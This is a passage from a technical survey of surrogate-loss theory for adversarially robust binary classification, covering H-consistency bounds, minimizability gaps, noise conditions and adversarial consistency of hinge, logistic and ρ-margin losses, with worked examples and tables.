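The missing condition, also given in the corrigendum, is P-minimizability, which comes from Steinwart's general theory of surrogate losses. A loss is P-minimizable if, for every ε > 0, a single function in H comes within ε of the lowest conditional risk at every input. The minimizability gap is then zero. If both the surrogate and the target loss are P-minimizable, calibration implies consistency on the distribution P. In the example with points at −0.3 and 0.3, the adversarial zero-one loss is P-minimizable but the ρ-margin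 loss is not.

The main results on calibration survived the correction. Under the standard definition, the condition for a calibrated loss becomes φ(γ) + φ(−γ) > φ(s) + φ(−s) for every s above γ and up to 1, together with a somewhat stronger assumption on the shape of the loss. The ρ-margin loss meets both whenever ρ > γ. It is therefore calibrated over unit-norm linear functions but not consistent. (In its review of related work, the corrigendum describes the 2021 theorem as showing that no continuous margin loss is "calibrated"; the theorem concerns consistency.)

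Bao and colleagues also redid their simulations, after Awasthi and colleagues traced a conflict between the two papers' experiments to an incorrect value for the best adversarial risk in the original simulations. They used two synthetic datasets in the plane. In "twonorm", each class is a round Gaussian cloud, centred at (0.3, 0.3) or (−0.3, −0.3). In "advnorm", the clouds are wider and the positive points nearest the boundary have their labels flipped. The adversarial estimation error tended to zero on both datasets with the ramp and sigmoid losses, but not with the logistic loss. The hinge loss came close to the best risk only on twonorm.

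They take the calibrated losses' success as a sign that consistency can hold outside the known sufficient conditions, and they describe a full characterisation as an open problem. But the twonorm results are weak evidence about the losses, because twonorm's classes are mirror images of each other. By symmetry, the exact minimiser of the logistic risk points in the same direction as the most robust classifier. If the logistic loss failed there, the likely cause is the optimisation, which took 3,000 gradient steps of fixed size and rescaled the parameters after each one. Advnorm is a more informative test because its flipped labels break this symmetry.

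### Letting the weights grow

The impossibility theorem depends on the fixed norm. If H is instead closed under scaling and its functions are continuous, an elementary derivation shows that the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is H-consistent for every distribution.

Let m be the worst margin of h at an example. Multiplying h by a constant c > 0 changes the worst margin to cm.

1. If m ≤ 0, the ρ-margin loss of c·h is 1 for every c. If m > 0, the loss is 0 once c is at least ρ/m. As c grows, the loss therefore tends to ℓ_γ(h, x, y) at every example.
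2. The loss never exceeds 1, so its expected value converges as well, and R_φ̃(c·h) tends to R_γ(h). Every c·h belongs to H, so R_φ̃(H) ≤ R_γ(H).
3. The surrogate is never below the adversarial zero-one loss, so R_φ̃(H) ≥ R_γ(H). The two are equal.

Subtracting this common value from both sides of R_γ(h) ≤ R_φ̃(h) gives, for every h in H,

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ R_φ̃(h) − R_φ̃(H).

This is an H-consistency bound with no gap terms. It covers linear functions with unlimited weights and bias, and one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with unlimited output weights. Long and Servedio used the same technique, but their loss was unbounded and they needed a classifier with no errors. Scaling does not help the hinge loss in general, because scaling by a large c also multiplies the penalty for every remaining error.

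With points at −0.3 and 0.3, the function wx has a surrogate risk of 1 − 0.2w for w up to 5, and zero beyond that. The constant 1 has a risk of 0.5, so wx has the lower risk when w exceeds 2.5. If w is capped at W = 2, minimising the surrogate selects a classifier that is wrong on half the data. Raising the cap to W = 3 leads it to select one that is right on all the data, although the decision boundary of wx is the same under both caps.

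A limit on the norm still leaves a weaker guarantee. Take a linear function h with ‖w‖ = W and suppose that the limit on the bias does not get in the way. Its ρ-margin loss is zero at any input where it would withstand an adversary of radius γ + ρ/W, and at most 1 elsewhere. If ĥ minimises the surrogate over the bounded family, then

R_γ(ĥ) ≤ R_φ̃(ĥ) ≤ R_φ̃(h) ≤ R_{γ+ρ/W}(h).

So ĥ does at least as well against radius γ as the best linear classifier does against the larger radius γ + ρ/W. For γ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and W = 10, the larger radius is 0.2. The difference between the two radii matters when many inputs are at a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 from the best boundary, and it shrinks to zero as W grows. Reducing ρ has the same effect as raising the limits on the weights and the bias.

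A regulariser, which adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss, has a similar effect to a norm limit. In the same example, suppose the weights are unlimited and λw² is added to the surrogate risk, with the bias unpenalised. The robust classifier 5x then has a total of 25λ and the constant 1 has a total of 0.5, so the learner chooses the robust classifier when λ is below 0.02 and a constant when it is above. No fixed positive λ works for every distribution, because separating the two points requires larger weights as they move closer to the adversary's reach. The penalty has to shrink towards zero as training data accumulate for the guarantee to return.

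### The same failure without an adversary

Restricting H can make the minimiser of a surrogate loss a poor classifier even without adversarial attacks. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, proved that for any convex loss and any ν > 0, there are distributions where some linear classifier has a zero-one error rate of at most ν but the linear classifier that minimises the convex loss has an error rate arbitrarily close to 1.

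Their example has four points on the line. With ν = 0.1 and the inner points at a distance of 0.1 from the origin, it looks like this:

| Input | Label | Probability | Margin of x | Margin of −x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0.05 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.05 | −1 | 1 |

The classifier x labels the two inner points correctly and has an error rate of 0.1. Its hinge risk is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.01. The classifier −x has an error rate of 0.9 but a hinge risk of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, the lowest of any linear function. The outer points are rare, but they are ten times as far from the boundary, and a convex loss penalises large errors heavily. Scaling x up to 10x reduces the loss on the inner points to zero, but the outer points alone then give a hinge risk of 1.1. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 gives 10x a risk of 0.1, equal to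 its error rate.

Minimising the hinge loss over all measurable functions would classify all four points correctly, so the failure is due entirely to the restriction to linear functions. In the attacked example with points at −a and a, the failure is due to the adversary instead. The balls around the two points both contain 0, so no function can be robust at both, and the hinge risk cannot fall below 1 even without the restriction. Without the adversary, minimising the hinge loss gives a linear function with a positive slope that classifies both points correctly.

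One can separate the two causes by rewriting the minimizability gap as

M(H) = [R(H) − R(all)] + M(all) − E[C(H, x) − C(all, x)].

The first term is the approximation error. M(all) is the gap over all measurable functions. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* proves that M(all) is zero for any loss that depends only on the score at x, so without an adversary the whole gap comes from restricting the class. With an adversary, M(all) can be positive, which is one reason Zhong considers the gap critical to the study of adversarial surrogates. The last term is zero in both examples because, for each point, some linear function has zero loss there.

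| Example | Loss | Approximation error | M(all) | M(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, attacked | Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two points, attacked | Adversarial zero-one | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four points, not attacked | Hinge | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Four points, not attacked | Zero-one | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Restricting the class is also why the ρ-margin loss fails at −0.3 and 0.3. Without an adversary, the classifier x has margins of 0.3 and a surrogate risk of 0.7, which is still worse than the constant classifier's 0.5.

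Ben-David and colleagues argue that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's notion of calibration is relevant only when the family contains the best classifier of all. They instead give a guarantee under a weaker assumption. If some linear function with a weight norm of at most W has a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the data, then the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error rate of at most (W + 1)ν. No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two, because for each one there are distributions on which the minimiser's error rate is at least the smaller of (W + 1)ν/2 and 1/2. With W = 10 and ν = 0.01, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate is 11% for the hinge loss, and it cannot be below 5.5% for any convex loss.

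Some other convex losses can be much worse than the hinge loss. The worst-case error grows with the square of W for the squared hinge loss and exponentially for the exponential loss, until it reaches a constant level. For large W, the logistic loss behaves much like the hinge loss. These worst-case comparisons give a reason to prefer some of these losses over others, which calibration does not, since all four are calibrated in ordinary classification.

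The hinge guarantee extends to adversarial attacks by the same reasoning. Let S be the largest absolute score that any function in H gives to an attacked input. If some h in H has a worst margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the data, its adversarial hinge risk is at most (1 + S)ν, because the loss is zero where the margin is at least 1 and at most 1 + S elsewhere. The minimiser's adversarial hinge risk is no higher, and its adversarial risk is at most its adversarial hinge risk, so (1 + S)ν bounds both. The guarantee is useful when ν is small compared with 1/(1 + S). For the two points at −a and a, ν is at least 1/2 and the bound is at least 1, so it gives no information.

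## For which data distributions do the guarantees hold?

Minimising a surrogate loss can miss the best classifier in H when the two labels are nearly equally likely or when the minimizability gap is positive. Conditions on the data can remove either problem, but most remove only one.

### Robustly realizable data

A distribution is robustly realizable if some function in H has an adversarial risk of zero. The label is then certain at almost every input, since no function can be robustly correct for both labels at once. In their 2021 paper, Awasthi and colleagues proved that a surrogate is H-consistent on such a distribution under two further conditions:

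- The surrogate is H-calibrated.
- Some function in H attains the lowest surrogate risk of any measurable function.

When labels are deterministic, the lowest possible ρ-margin risk is zero. For this loss, the second condition therefore requires some function in H to have zero loss on almost every example.

The proof is short once one writes it in terms of regrets.

1. If a function in H attains the lowest surrogate risk of all, it also attains the lowest conditional risk at almost every input. The surrogate's minimizability gap is then zero.
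2. The average surrogate regret of hₙ therefore equals its surrogate estimation error, which tends to zero.
3. By calibration, the adversarial regret also tends to zero on average. This average is the adversarial estimation error plus the adversarial gap. Neither is negative, so both vanish.

These steps do not require the best adversarial risk to be zero. Zhong's thesis likewise derives consistency for the supremum-based ρ-margin loss from a zero surrogate gap alone. Realizability matters indirectly, because a calibrated surrogate can have a zero gap only if the adversarial loss has one too (step 3). This condition rules out data where inputs of opposite classes have overlapping perturbation balls.

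For supremum-based losses, the condition on the surrogate must be stated for the attacked loss φ̃. The first version of the 2021 paper states it for the ordinary loss φ, which is too weak. For example, suppose the inputs −0.3 and 0.3 are equally likely, with labels −1 and +1, and let γ = 0.29, W = 4 and B = ρ = 1. The function 4x has margins of 1.2 before the attack, so its ordinary ρ-margin risk is zero. Under attack, its worst margins fall to 0.04, so its adversarial risk is still zero but its supremum-based risk is 0.96. The constant function 1 has the lowest supremum-based risk in H, 0.5, but its adversarial risk is also 0.5.

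The theorem for ordinary margin losses also allows the surrogate risk of the best function in H to exceed the lowest surrogate risk by a small slack. Calibration assigns a surrogate tolerance δ to each target error ε, and the guarantee covers only those ε whose δ exceeds this slack.

### The Segments experiment

Awasthi and colleagues tested these conditions on Segments, a robustly realizable distribution in the plane. Half of the data has label +1 and is distributed uniformly on the vertical segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994). The other half has label −1 and lies on the reflection of this segment through the origin. H contains the unit-norm linear functions. The weight vector (1, 0) gives every example a margin of 0.109, which exceeds γ = 0.1, so its adversarial risk is zero.

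They minimised six losses of the unattacked margin t, using ten million samples. The hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses are shifted by 0.2.

| Loss | Listed as calibrated | Lowest surrogate risk in H | Angle of the weight vector | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | no | 0.6907 | 1.3548 | 0.0701 |
| Logistic | no | 0.8078 | 1.3341 | 0.0763 |
| Ramp | yes | 0.3454 | 1.3548 | 0.0781 |
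| Sigmoid | yes | 0.4247 | 1.3498 | 0.0777 |
| max(0, 0.05 − t) | no | 0 | 0.5236 | 0.0111 |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge and ramp minimisers have the same angle, so their adversarial risks should be equal. On these data the shifted ramp loss is half the shifted hinge loss near the minimiser. A direct calculation at that angle gives an adversarial risk of 0.079, so the 0.0701 reported for the hinge loss is probably a misprint.

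Calibration did not help the ramp and sigmoid losses here because no unit-norm function reduces their risk to zero. Tilting the weight vector towards the vertical raises most margins well above 0.109, which lowers the average loss, but pushes those near the bottom of the segment below 0.1.

The loss max(0, 0.05 − t) fails for a different reason. It is zero at every margin of 0.05 or more, so (1, 0) minimises it, but so do many other directions. The one in the table gets only 1.1% of the data wrong under attack. If (1, 0) is instead tilted by 0.059 radians the opposite way, every margin is still at least 0.05 and the surrogate risk is still zero, but 85% of the margins fall below 0.1. An exact minimiser of an uncalibrated loss can therefore be wrong under attack on most of a realizable distribution.

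Whether the ρ-margin loss succeeds depends on ρ. Its minimiser is robust for ρ between 0.1 and about 0.138, by direct calculation. At ρ = 0.2, the condition ρ > γ still holds, but the minimiser is at an angle of 0.69 and has an adversarial risk of about 0.026. A learner would have to know the data's robust margin in advance to choose a ρ that gives a robust minimiser.

### When the weights can grow

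If H is closed under scaling, convex losses also succeed on robustly realizable data, provided the loss φ is non-increasing, tends to zero for large margins and satisfies φ(0) > 0. The hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses all meet these conditions on φ.

1. Suppose a continuous function f in H has an adversarial risk of zero. Its worst margin m is then positive on almost every example.
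2. The loss of c·f on an example is φ(cm). This is at most φ(0) and tends to zero as c grows, so the expected loss also tends to zero, and R_φ̃(H) = 0.
3. If h makes an error under attack, its worst margin is zero or negative and its surrogate loss is at least φ(0). Hence φ̃/φ(0) is never below ℓ_γ.

Since both R_γ(H) and R_φ̃(H) are zero, every h in H satisfies

R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ [R_φ̃(h) − R_φ̃(H)]/φ(0).

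*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) also proves a bound for realizable distributions that requires φ(0) > 0, and the proof carries over to adversarial risks. The bound doesn't contradict the negative theorem for convex losses because that theorem's counterexample needs evenly split labels.

In Segments, the direction (1, 0) has a robust margin of 0.109 − 0.1 = 0.009 per unit of weight. The adversarial hinge risk therefore reaches zero once the norm is 1/0.009, or about 111. A calculation for different norm limits shows that the minimiser is already robust at limits well below 111.

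| Limit on ‖w‖ | Adversarial risk of the minimiser of the supremum-based hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.008 |
| 27 or more | 0 |

The hinge loss thus fails in the experiment because the norm is fixed. With larger weights, most examples reach a margin of 1 and stop contributing to the loss, so only the examples near the boundary determine the direction of the weight vector.

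The argument holds only if the adversarial risk is exactly zero, because scaling up the weights also increases an unbounded loss on any examples that are still misclassified.

The bound also does not imply that a lower surrogate risk means a lower adversarial risk. A classifier with a worst-case margin of 0.001 on every example makes no errors under attack, but its hinge risk is 0.999. A classifier with a worst-case margin of −0.001 on 99% of the data and 1 on the rest has an adversarial risk of 0.99 but a lower hinge risk, about 0.991. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues prove that such reversals occur at every positive perturbation budget for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher classification error. The bound is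 informative only when the surrogate risk is small compared with φ(0).

### Labels that are never close to even

The Massart noise condition deals with evenly split labels directly. It requires the probability η(x) of label +1 to stay at least β away from 1/2 at almost every input, for some β between 0 and 1/2. Under this condition, Zhong gives a bound for the supremum-based hinge and sigmoid losses over the bounded linear functions:

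R_γ(h) − R_γ(H) ≤ (1 + 2β)/(4βτ) · [R_φ̃(h) − R_φ̃(H) + M_φ̃(H)],

where τ is min{B, 1} for the hinge loss and tanh(kB) for the sigmoid. For one-hidden-layer networks, ΛB replaces B.

The factor comes from comparing regrets at one input. Let p be the probability of the more likely label, and take the hinge loss with B ≥ 1. A function whose scores change sign in the ball has an adversarial regret of p and a hinge regret of at least 2p − 1. The ratio p/(2p − 1) grows without limit as p approaches 1/2, so no useful bound holds for all distributions. Under the Massart condition, p is at least 1/2 + β, and the ratio is at most (1 + 2β)/(4β). For a robustly wrong prediction, the ratio of adversarial regret to hinge regret is at most 1.

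Zhong does not list the logistic loss, but the same comparison works for it. If the bias is unbounded, the smallest logistic regret of a sign change is 1 minus the label's entropy in bits.

| β | Least probability of the likelier label | Factor for the hinge loss | Factor for the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 25.5 | about 1,770 |

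With β = 0.1 and no gap, a surrogate estimation error of 0.01 implies an adversarial estimation error of at most 0.03 for the hinge loss and 0.21 for the logistic loss. In ordinary classification over all measurable functions, Zhong's logistic bound under the same noise condition has a factor of about 6.9 if the excess logistic risk is at most 0.029. The adversarial logistic factor is three times as large because a sign change at an input with p = 0.6 has a regret of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for a wrong prediction.

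When β = 1/2 and B ≥ 1, the hinge bound reduces to R_γ(h) ≤ R_φ̃(h), which holds on any distribution.

### What the Massart condition leaves open

The Massart condition does not limit the surrogate gap M_φ̃(H), which remains in the bound. When two inputs of opposite classes are within the adversary's reach, the zero function minimises the hinge surrogate even if both labels are certain. With label noise, a convex loss can fail even when the perturbation balls do not overlap.

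Take two equally likely inputs, −a and a. Let the labels be −1 and +1 respectively, but flip each one with probability q < 1/2, so that β = 1/2 − q. For a linear function wx + b, the worst margin averaged over inputs and labels is

(1 − 2q)wa − γ|w|.

The bias cancels because the two inputs are mirror images. If γ ≥ (1 − 2q)a, this average is at most zero for every w. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss is then at least φ(0) for every convex, non-increasing φ, and the zero function attains that value. In terms of the noise condition, the failure starts at γ = 2βa. Without noise, the threshold is a, the radius at which the two balls first touch.

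With a = 0.5, q = 0.1 and γ = 0.45, the balls are disjoint and the function x is robustly correct except when the label is flipped, so the best adversarial risk in H is 0.1. Yet the zero function minimises the supremum-based hinge, logistic and exponential risks, and its adversarial risk is 1. For the hinge loss with B ≥ 1, the lowest risk in H is 1 and the average of the lowest conditional risks is 0.2, so the gap is 0.8. The Massart factor at β = 0.4 is 1.125, so the bound allows an adversarial estimation error of up to 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is exactly the zero function's error.

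This problem does not arise with a weaker adversary. With γ = 0.1 and W ≥ 2.5, the hinge minimiser is 2.5x, which has the lowest possible adversarial risk. The hinge risk is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05, so the bound still allows an excess error of about 0.056, although the actual excess is zero.

For linear functions and the hinge loss, some gap is unavoidable when labels are noisy and each label is more likely at some inputs. If neither label is certain at an input, the lowest conditional risk requires a score of 1 or −1, depending on the more likely label, throughout the perturbation ball around it. A linear function that takes both values also varies within every ball, so it cannot meet this requirement.

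Even in ordinary classification, assuming Massart noise does not guarantee that minimising the hinge loss over a restricted class reaches the lowest error rate in that class. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) considers inputs distributed uniformly over the unit disc. A linear rule sets the labels, and noise flips each one with a bounded probability. For any such bound, however small, and any scale of the hinge loss, minimising the hinge loss over linear classifiers fails to reach the lowest error rate on some distribution of this kind. The best possible classifier in these examples is linear, so the zero-one approximation error is zero, but the hinge loss still has a gap because the scores that minimise it over all functions are not linear.

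### Allowing some nearly even labels

The Massart condition forbids any input with nearly even labels. The Tsybakov noise condition instead requires them to be rare. Write u(x) = |2η(x) − 1| for the difference between the two label probabilities. For some constant K and some α between 0 and 1, the condition is

P(u(x) ≤ t) ≤ K·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. With α = 1/2, for instance, the probability of a difference below t is at most proportional to t.

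Mohri and Zhong (2025) weaken this further in *Beyond Tsybakov*. Their model margin noise condition counts an ambiguous input only if the function h disagrees with the best possible prediction there. The condition must hold for every h in H, with the same K and α. Ambiguous inputs therefore don't count against it if every function in H predicts the likelier label there.

Their example has inputs uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, where η rises from 1/2 as a power of x. If the power is high enough, too many inputs have η close to 1/2 for the Tsybakov condition to hold at the chosen α. They then let H contain only the best classifier, which satisfies the new condition trivially but leaves nothing to learn. A larger family also satisfies the condition if every function in it predicts +1 for x below 1/2 and may switch to −1 at some point above it, because the functions then disagree only where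 η is well away from 1/2.

For smooth losses such as the logistic loss, the condition improves the exponent in the H-consistency bound from 1/2 to 1/(2 − α) if the best error rate in H equals the lowest error rate of any classifier. At α = 1/2, the exponent is 2/3, so a surrogate estimation error of 0.0001 limits the zero-one error to about 0.002 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

These bounds are for the ordinary zero-one loss and do not carry over unchanged to the adversarial loss. In ordinary classification, a wrong prediction at an input with u = 0.01 has a regret of 0.01. Under attack, a sign change at the same input has a regret of 0.505, although the hinge regret may still be 0.01.

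The lemma behind their theorem gives a weaker adversarial bound by an elementary derivation. Let S be the surrogate estimation error plus its gap for the supremum-based hinge loss with B ≥ 1, and let D be the set of inputs where the scores of h change sign in the ball.

1. The hinge regret on D is at least u(x), so the average of u(x) over D, counting other inputs as zero, is at most S.
2. The Tsybakov condition limits how much of D can have a small u. Following the proof of the lemma, P(D) ≤ c·S^α, where c = K^(1−α)/α^α.
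3. The adversarial regret is 1/2 + u(x)/2 on D and at most u(x) elsewhere. Its average is therefore at most S + ½·c·S^α.

This average is the adversarial estimation error plus its gap. If u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then α = 1/2, K = 1 and c is about 1.41. If the total S is 0.01, the adversarial estimation error is at most about 0.08. The limit is 0.505 with no noise condition and 0.01 in ordinary classification. The hinge guarantee can therefore still be useful when ambiguous inputs are rare, but with an adversary the bound shrinks as S^α instead of linearly in S, and S still includes the surrogate gap.

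### Gaussian classes

Minimising a surrogate over a restricted class of classifiers can still reach the best adversarial risk in that class when the distribution satisfies none of these conditions. Suppose the data for each label are Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, centred at μ for label +1 and at −μ for label −1. The two Gaussians overlap, so no classifier has an adversarial risk of zero, and η passes continuously through 1/2 between them, so the Massart condition fails. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) showed in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that minimising any strictly decreasing surrogate recovers the most robust direction among linear classifiers without a bias.

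For a weight vector w of Euclidean norm 1, the worst margin follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ − γ and variance σ². Only the mean depends on w. Raising it lowers both the expected value of every strictly decreasing loss and the probability of a margin at or below zero, so the surrogate risk and the adversarial risk are both lowest when w points along μ. With ‖μ‖ = 1, σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the lowest adversarial risk is about 0.08, and minimising the hinge, logistic or sigmoid loss reaches it.

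A bias makes the result depend on the loss. Let σ = 1, and let π₊ and π₋ be the proportions of the two classes. For γ < ‖μ‖, Dobriban and colleagues place the most robust boundary at

ln(π₋/π₊)/(2(‖μ‖ − γ))

along the direction of μ. When the classes are equally large, this is zero for every γ, so ordinary training would find the same classifier. When they are not, the boundary moves further towards the smaller class as γ grows.

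The supremum-based logistic loss finds this boundary exactly, if the limits on the weights and bias allow it. Subtracting γ‖w‖ from every margin is equivalent to moving each cloud a distance γ towards the other. The moved clouds are still Gaussian with equal variances, so the log-odds of the labels are linear in x, and minimising the logistic loss recovers them. The hinge loss only approximates the best boundary. With 70% of the data in the positive class, ‖μ‖ = 1.3 and γ = 0.3, the best boundary is at −0.424, the hinge minimiser's is at about −0.429, and the one from logistic training without an adversary is at −0.326.

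So the loss with the weaker Massart bound does better here. The general bounds rank losses by their worst case over many distributions, and the ranking may be different for a particular distribution.

### Checking the conditions on real data

One can test robust realizability on a sample. If two examples with opposite labels lie within 2γ of each other, no function is robust at both. For linear functions, one can also look for weights w and a bias b that satisfy y(w·x + b) − γ‖w‖ ≥ 1 on every example. This is a convex problem, and it has a solution exactly when some linear function is robust on the whole sample. For networks, failure to find a robust function is only weak evidence that none exists, because training may have missed one.

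A sample cannot establish that the risk is exactly zero. If a classifier makes no errors under attack on 10,000 fresh examples, its adversarial risk is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The scaling argument for convex losses requires zero risk, since even a few examples with large negative margins can outweigh the rest. The CIFAR10 network that Yin and colleagues cite shows that near-realizability on the training set is even weaker evidence.

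The noise conditions are harder to test, because most datasets record one label for each input, and one label does not reveal η(x). Repeated labelling would measure how often annotators disagree, but β depends on the worst case over almost all inputs. The Massart condition also probably fails in many problems, because η must cross 1/2 if the inputs form a connected region, η varies continuously over it, and each label is more likely somewhere in it. Model margin noise is even harder to verify, because it involves the unknown best possible classifier and every function in H.

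One can test directly whether classes are Gaussian, and Dobriban and colleagues argue that this assumption approximates many datasets well. But their calibration result covers only linear classifiers, and a small departure from the assumption can matter, as with the flipped labels in Bao and colleagues' advnorm data.

A learner needs none of these assumptions if the supremum-based surrogate risk is low, because for losses with φ(0) = 1 that risk is an upper bound on the adversarial risk and therefore on the estimation error. One can estimate the surrogate risk from a large held-out sample if one computes the inner maximum exactly or bounds it from above. Using an attack that misses the worst perturbation would underestimate the risk. The surrogate risk of Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR10 network is too high for this bound to be useful.

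## What changes when every measurable function is allowed?

When every measurable function is allowed, a family that is too small cannot be the cause of failure, so comparing this case with the restricted one separates failures caused by the adversary from those caused by the family. A loss is adversarially consistent if every sequence of measurable functions that minimises its supremum-based risk also minimises the adversarial risk. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved that no convex margin loss has this property for all distributions. They considered it premature to study restricted families because the link between H-calibration and H-consistency was unclear even without an adversary.

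### A single point that doubles the risk

Their counterexample puts all the data at one input with evenly split labels. Natalie Frank's *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* describes a version in which the data are spread out. Both classes are equally likely and uniform over the same ball of radius γ around the origin, and the learner's functions are

fₙ(x) = 1/n for x ≠ 0, and fₙ(0) = −1/n.

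The centre has probability zero, so without an adversary fₙ and the constant 1/n both have an error rate of 1/2, the lowest possible. An adversary can move any input in the ball to the centre, where the score of fₙ is negative, or to a point where it is positive. The adversary can therefore cause an error under either label, so fₙ has an adversarial risk of 1, while the constant's is still 1/2.

The surrogate loss of fₙ is φ(−1/n) under both labels, which is 1 + 1/n for the hinge loss. This loss tends to φ(0) as n grows. If φ is convex, no function has a surrogate risk below φ(0) on these data, so the sequence minimises the surrogate risk while its adversarial risk stays at 1.

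The sequence converges to the zero function, which is an exact minimiser of the surrogate. If a score of zero counts as a prediction of +1, the zero function is optimal, but functions arbitrarily close to it are not. This cannot happen in ordinary classification, where, if infinite scores are allowed, a loss is consistent exactly when all its exact minimisers are optimal.

Meunier and colleagues object to counting a zero score as an error under both labels. With that convention, the zero function has an error rate of 1 on a single input with evenly split labels, so convex losses would be inconsistent even without an adversary. The counterexample with the functions fₙ does not depend on the convention, because these functions are never zero.

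### The condition on the loss

In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed determined exactly which losses are adversarially consistent. Let

C*(η) = inf over all scores s of η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s),

the lowest conditional risk at an input whose label is +1 with probability η. Suppose that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and tends to zero for large margins. Then φ is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

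C*(1/2) < φ(0).

A score of zero has a conditional risk of φ(0), so C*(1/2) cannot exceed φ(0). If the two are equal, the ball example applies and the loss is not adversarially consistent.

| Loss | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | no |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 1/2 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid, 1 − tanh(t − 0.2) | 1.197 | 1 | yes |

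Meunier and colleagues had already shown that essentially the same condition determines whether a loss is calibrated over all functions. They conjectured that shifted sigmoids are also consistent, and the theorem confirms this.

Under the condition, scores near zero have a conditional risk that exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed amount at every input. If s lies between −c and c, then φ(s) and φ(−s) are both at least φ(c), so the conditional risk is at least φ(c) for every η. The lowest conditional risk is at most C*(1/2). The regret of s is therefore at least φ(c) − C*(1/2), which is positive when c is small enough. For the ρ-margin loss with c = ρ/4, it is at least 1/4. A function like fₙ therefore cannot come close to the lowest surrogate risk.

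### Letting the adversary move first

This observation about single scores does not directly give a theorem about risks, because even an unrestricted learner cannot minimise the adversarial loss at each input separately. The score at one point affects the loss at every input within γ of it. Frank and Niles-Weed address this by reversing the order in which the learner and adversary act. The adversary first moves the data of each class by at most γ, without seeing the classifier, and the learner then faces an ordinary classification problem on the moved data.

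Let η* be the probability of label +1 at a moved input, and let E* be the average over moved inputs. The minimax theorems behind the proof state that

- R_γ(all) is the largest value of E*[min{η*, 1 − η*}] over all such attacks.
- R_φ̃(all) is the largest value of E*[C*(η*)] over all such attacks.

One direction is easy, because an adversary who sees the classifier does at least as much damage as one who doesn't. The theorems mainly prove the other direction. It requires that the learner can choose the best score at each moved input, so it does not carry over to a restricted family.

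For example, if two inputs at −0.1 and 0.1 have opposite labels and γ = 0.2, the adversary moves both to 0, where the labels are evenly split. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore 1/2, and the lowest hinge risk is C*(1/2) = 1. Overlapping perturbation balls cause the same failure as evenly split labels because η* is 1/2 in both cases.

When every measurable function is allowed, the lowest conditional risk at an input is the same with and without an adversary, because a function can be constant throughout the ball around that input. The minimizability gap M(all) is therefore the amount by which the best attack raises the average of C*. In the two-point example, the best attack raises this average from 0 to 1 for the hinge loss.

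The proof that the condition is sufficient has four steps.

1. Suppose that fₙ minimises the supremum-based risk, and consider an optimal attack. By duality, fₙ also minimises the ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data. In the limit, an adversary who sees fₙ cannot raise its surrogate loss any further.
2. Any loss with C*(1/2) < φ(0) is also consistent without an adversary, so the error rate of fₙ on the moved data tends to its minimum.
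3. Scores between −c and c have a regret bounded away from zero, so they become rare on the moved data. Flipping the sign of a correct score above c raises the surrogate loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c). The adversary therefore cannot gain many extra errors without also raising the surrogate loss, which step 1 rules out.
4. The adversarial risk of fₙ therefore tends to the lowest error rate on the moved data, which is at most R_γ(all).

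For a convex loss, step 3 breaks down. The sign of fₙ can change between two points whose losses differ by almost nothing.

The table applies this to examples in which a surrogate misses the best linear function.

| Data | Surrogate that fails over linear functions | η* after the best attack | With every function allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, evenly split labels | Hinge, logistic | 1/2 | still fails |
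| −0.1 and 0.1, opposite labels, γ = 0.2 | Hinge, logistic | 1/2 | still fails |
| −0.5 and 0.5, 10% of labels flipped, γ = 0.45 | Hinge, logistic | 0.1 and 0.9 | succeeds |
| −0.3 and 0.3, opposite labels, γ = 0.1, weight at most 1 | ρ-margin with ρ = 1 | 0 and 1 | succeeds |
| Four points on the line, no attack | Hinge | 0 and 1 | succeeds |

Only the failures in the first two rows come from the adversary alone. In the third row, a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at the origin, which no linear function can do, has a hinge risk of 0.2 and an adversarial risk of 0.1, both the lowest possible.

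### A bound for the ρ-margin loss

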